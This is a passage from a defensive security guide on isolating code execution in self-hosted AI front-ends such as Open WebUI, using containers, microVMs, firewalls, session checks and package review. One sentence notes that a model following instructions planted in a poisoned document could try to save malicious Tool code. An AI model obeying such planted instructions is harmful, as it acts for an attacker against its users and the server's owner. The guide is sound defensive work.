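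A container gives the code a separate view of files and processes, and can limit how much processor time and memory it uses. Open WebUI's *Security Best Practices* gives an example that limits Open Terminal to 2 GB of memory and two processors. A cryptocurrency miner in that container would still earn money for the attacker, but it couldn't slow down the whole machine.

A container protects the rest of the machine from an in-process Tool, but not the chats, because it has to surround the whole front-end, including the database connection and the provider keys. No container setting can restrict the weather tool without also restricting the server it runs in. A separate tool server or runner can have its own container with almost nothing else inside.

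Owners can also accidentally undo the protection a container provides by giving it access to the *Docker socket*, the connection through which programs control Docker. Code inside the container can then start a new one that includes the machine's entire file system. Open WebUI describes this as effectively root access.

#### Sharing less of the kernel

Containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape from any of them. Two stronger designs reduce how much the code interacts with the shared kernel.

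A *user-space kernel*, such as gVisor, is a program that sits between the container and the real kernel. It handles most system calls itself and passes on only a limited set. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under it, and some programs don't work because it doesn't imitate Linux perfectly.

A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, gives the code its own kernel. Firecracker is one example. To reach the server, an attacker would have to break through that kernel and then through the layer that runs the virtual machine. A microVM uses more memory than a container, needs a processor that supports virtualization, and gives the administrator another system to keep up to date.

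This is too much trouble for a household server, but it makes more sense for a company where hundreds of people let models write and run programs, particularly if some of those people shouldn't see each other's files. Open Terminal has a simpler multi-user mode that gives each person a Linux account within one container, but Open WebUI warns that any of them could get root access in that container. It recommends this mode only for people who trust each other equally, and a separate container for each person otherwise.

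### Network access and secrets

Code without a network connection can't download a miner or send out a stolen key. Open WebUI's guide shows how to put Open Terminal on a private Docker network with no route to the internet. The front-end is on both this network and a public one, so it can pass requests to the terminal. The terminal can't contact anything outside the private network, but it can still contact the front-end, so the front-end's login must also block unauthorized requests from the terminal.

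The weather tool would be useless under this rule. The alternative is a list of permitted domains, which Open Terminal supports through `OPEN_TERMINAL_ALLOWED_DOMAINS`. At startup, the container sets up a firewall that allows only those domains, then gives up permission to change the firewall rules, so code that runs later can't loosen them. If the host prevents it from giving up that permission, the container stops with an error, which is inconvenient but much safer than running with a firewall an intruder can switch off.

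A list of allowed domains is only as strict as its most permissive entry. Open WebUI's example includes `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and upload files. The mining botnet that Markovic described hid its control addresses in a poem on GitHub, which this list would have let it read. A list for the front-end has the same weakness. It must include the model provider, and an attacker who has an account with that provider may be able to send stolen text to that account.

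A separate rule should limit which internal addresses the front-end can reach, because it rarely needs more than a few. Blocking the rest keeps an intruder from moving on to other systems, such as the office file server. The drawback is maintenance, since a new tool that uses the sales database will fail until someone adds the database's address to the rule.

Keeping secrets away from the code helps even when the other limits fail, because a runner that never receives the provider's key can't leak it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27496* describes how n8n's JavaScript runner could give a task a block of memory that still held data from earlier tasks, possibly including tokens. In external mode, only data from the runner's own process could leak this way. n8n's example configuration shuts a runner down after 15 idle seconds, which clears its memory, but a busy runner may handle tasks from different users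 without restarting.

n8n recommends a further rule that stops code from reading the environment variables of other processes through the system folder `/proc`. The front-end itself can't do without secrets, so the owner can only make them less valuable, for example with a provider key that has a low spending limit and a separate, read-only database account for each tool.

### Checks before code is saved

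If the editor stays inside the front-end, the server must restrict who can use it. A separate permission for code, such as `workspace.tools`, is a good start, but it fails when developers apply it to one request and forget another, as in the Tool-editing flaw that Rapid7 lists as CVE-2026-45395.

Developers can make such omissions less likely by putting the check in the routine that writes source code to the database, so that creating, editing, importing and the new feature for models all pass through it. If the check is in each request handler instead, every future developer has to remember to add it. A check in the database routine wouldn't have prevented the flaw that GitHub Security Lab found in chat requests. Preventing that flaw requires a similar central check where the server looks up a Tool to run it.

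#### Stolen sessions

An attacker with a stolen session token passes every permission check that the real user would, because the server treats the attacker as that user. Storing the token in an `HttpOnly` cookie instead of `localStorage` makes it harder to steal, because the browser sends the cookie with requests but hides it from scripts on the page. The browser also attaches cookies to some requests that other websites start, so developers must make the server reject those.

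An attacker's script running in the page doesn't need to read the token, because it can send the request to save a Tool from the victim's own browser, which adds the cookie. To prevent this, the server could require a *fresh login*, asking for the password or a security key immediately before it saves code. An attacker with only a stolen token would fail that check, and so would a model following instructions in a poisoned document. Developers would have to log in repeatedly while working on a Tool, so the server might accept one login for ten minutes, but an attacker could try to save code during that time. The script could also show a fake password box to steal the password.

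Open WebUI's tokens last four weeks by default. Administrators can shorten this with `JWT_EXPIRES_IN`, though everyone then has to log in more often. A shorter lifetime makes old tokens useless to an attacker, but it doesn't stop one who saves a Tool within a minute of stealing the token. After a suspected theft, changing the password or using "Sign out all devices" ends all of that account's sessions, even on a server without Redis.

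#### Refusing to start

Open Terminal won't start without an API key, and its command-line launcher generates one if the owner doesn't provide one, so the server is protected by default. Open WebUI could similarly refuse to run on a public address with its login switched off, which might have prevented the 2025 intrusion.

This is harder to build than it sounds because a server inside a Docker container can't tell whether the machine outside has opened its port to the internet or only to `localhost`. The developers could instead require a second setting with an unmistakable name, such as `ALLOW_ANYONE_TO_RUN_CODE`, whenever the login and the plugin system are in the unsafe combination. People would still copy it from quick-start guides, but at least some would stop to read the name.

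Refusing is also safer when the software can't decide whether to allow a request. Open WebUI fixed a bug that could create several first administrators by promoting nobody when the first registration is contested. This may confuse the owner for a few minutes, but it prevents a stranger from getting control of the server.

### Reviewed code and fixed versions

Review is the only one of these measures that checks an extension's purpose. It is also the least dependable, because it needs a person who can read Python, has time to do it and is alert when a malicious version arrives. Version numbers and signatures make the reviewer's job easier, but someone still has to read the code.

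Checking a package against a *hash*, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, is stricter than giving an exact version number in a Tool's header, because the installer can refuse a file that differs by a single character. The simplest way to use hashes with Open WebUI is to install the packages while building the server's image and turn off installation from headers, as Open WebUI advises for servers that run in several copies. Neither hashes nor exact version numbers help if the package was malicious when the administrator chose it, and a fixed version keeps its known flaws until somebody changes the number.

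A digital signature shows which publisher released an extension and that nobody has altered it since, so it helps against a tampered copy on a download server. It doesn't protect against a malicious publisher or a stolen signing key, and a green tick beside a plugin's name could easily give people too much confidence.

Waiting before installing a plugin update takes little effort and can keep out malicious code. Comfy banned the two malicious packs within days of their upload, so an administrator who waited a week before installing new versions would probably have avoided them. Updates to the front-end itself should be installed promptly. Version 0.13.0 of Open WebUI contains security fixes that the changelog deliberately omits, and the project urges everyone to install it as soon as possible. Installing it takes some preparation because the release changes the database and all copies of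 a server have to move to it at the same time. An approval process that delays front-end releases as long as plugins would leave the server open to attackers who compare the old code with the new.

### Five attack paths compared

In the table, "stops" means the attacker can't get code to run on anyone else's machine by that path. "Limits" means fewer attempts succeed or the code can reach less. The first column assumes nobody can switch the features back on from the web page. The second assumes the front-end accepts no extensions of its own, tools run on separate servers, and model-written Python runs in the browser.

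| Attack path | Extensions and code execution off | Code moved out of the front-end | Front-end in a restricted container | Strict login, permission and session checks | Reviewed extensions, fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login | Stops | Stops | Limits | Stops | Does not affect |
| Stolen session | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Does not affect |
| Missing check | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not affect |
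| Malicious import | Stops | Limits | Limits | Does not affect | Limits |
| Model-written code | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not affect |

Suppose an attacker uses a script in a shared chat to steal an administrator's session. If extensions are off, the server rejects any Tool the attacker tries to save, but the attacker can still create accounts and change settings. If the organisation's tools run on separate servers, the attacker also has no editor for writing a Tool, but can still call the existing tools as the administrator. That may be harmful if one of them can change customer records.

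When Tools run in the server's process inside a restricted container, a malicious Tool can still access the database and the provider keys, but it cannot reach the rest of the machine or the internal network unless the attacker can also escape the container. A list of permitted outbound addresses may stop the Tool from sending the data to the attacker's server, but not from showing it in a chat that the attacker can read.

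The strict checks act earlier in the attack. An `HttpOnly` cookie keeps the script from copying the token, and requiring a fresh login stops it from saving code unless the administrator types the password into a fake password box. Reviewing imports doesn't help here because the attacker wrote this Tool instead of importing it from the community site.

A missing check is the hardest path to close. Turning a feature off works only if the server checks that setting on every route, and a terminal server is safe only if the front-end connects each user to the right session, which it has failed to do in the past. An administrator can rely less on these checks by removing whatever the server doesn't need, such as an unused Jupyter container, so that if a request gets past a check, there is nothing to run its code.
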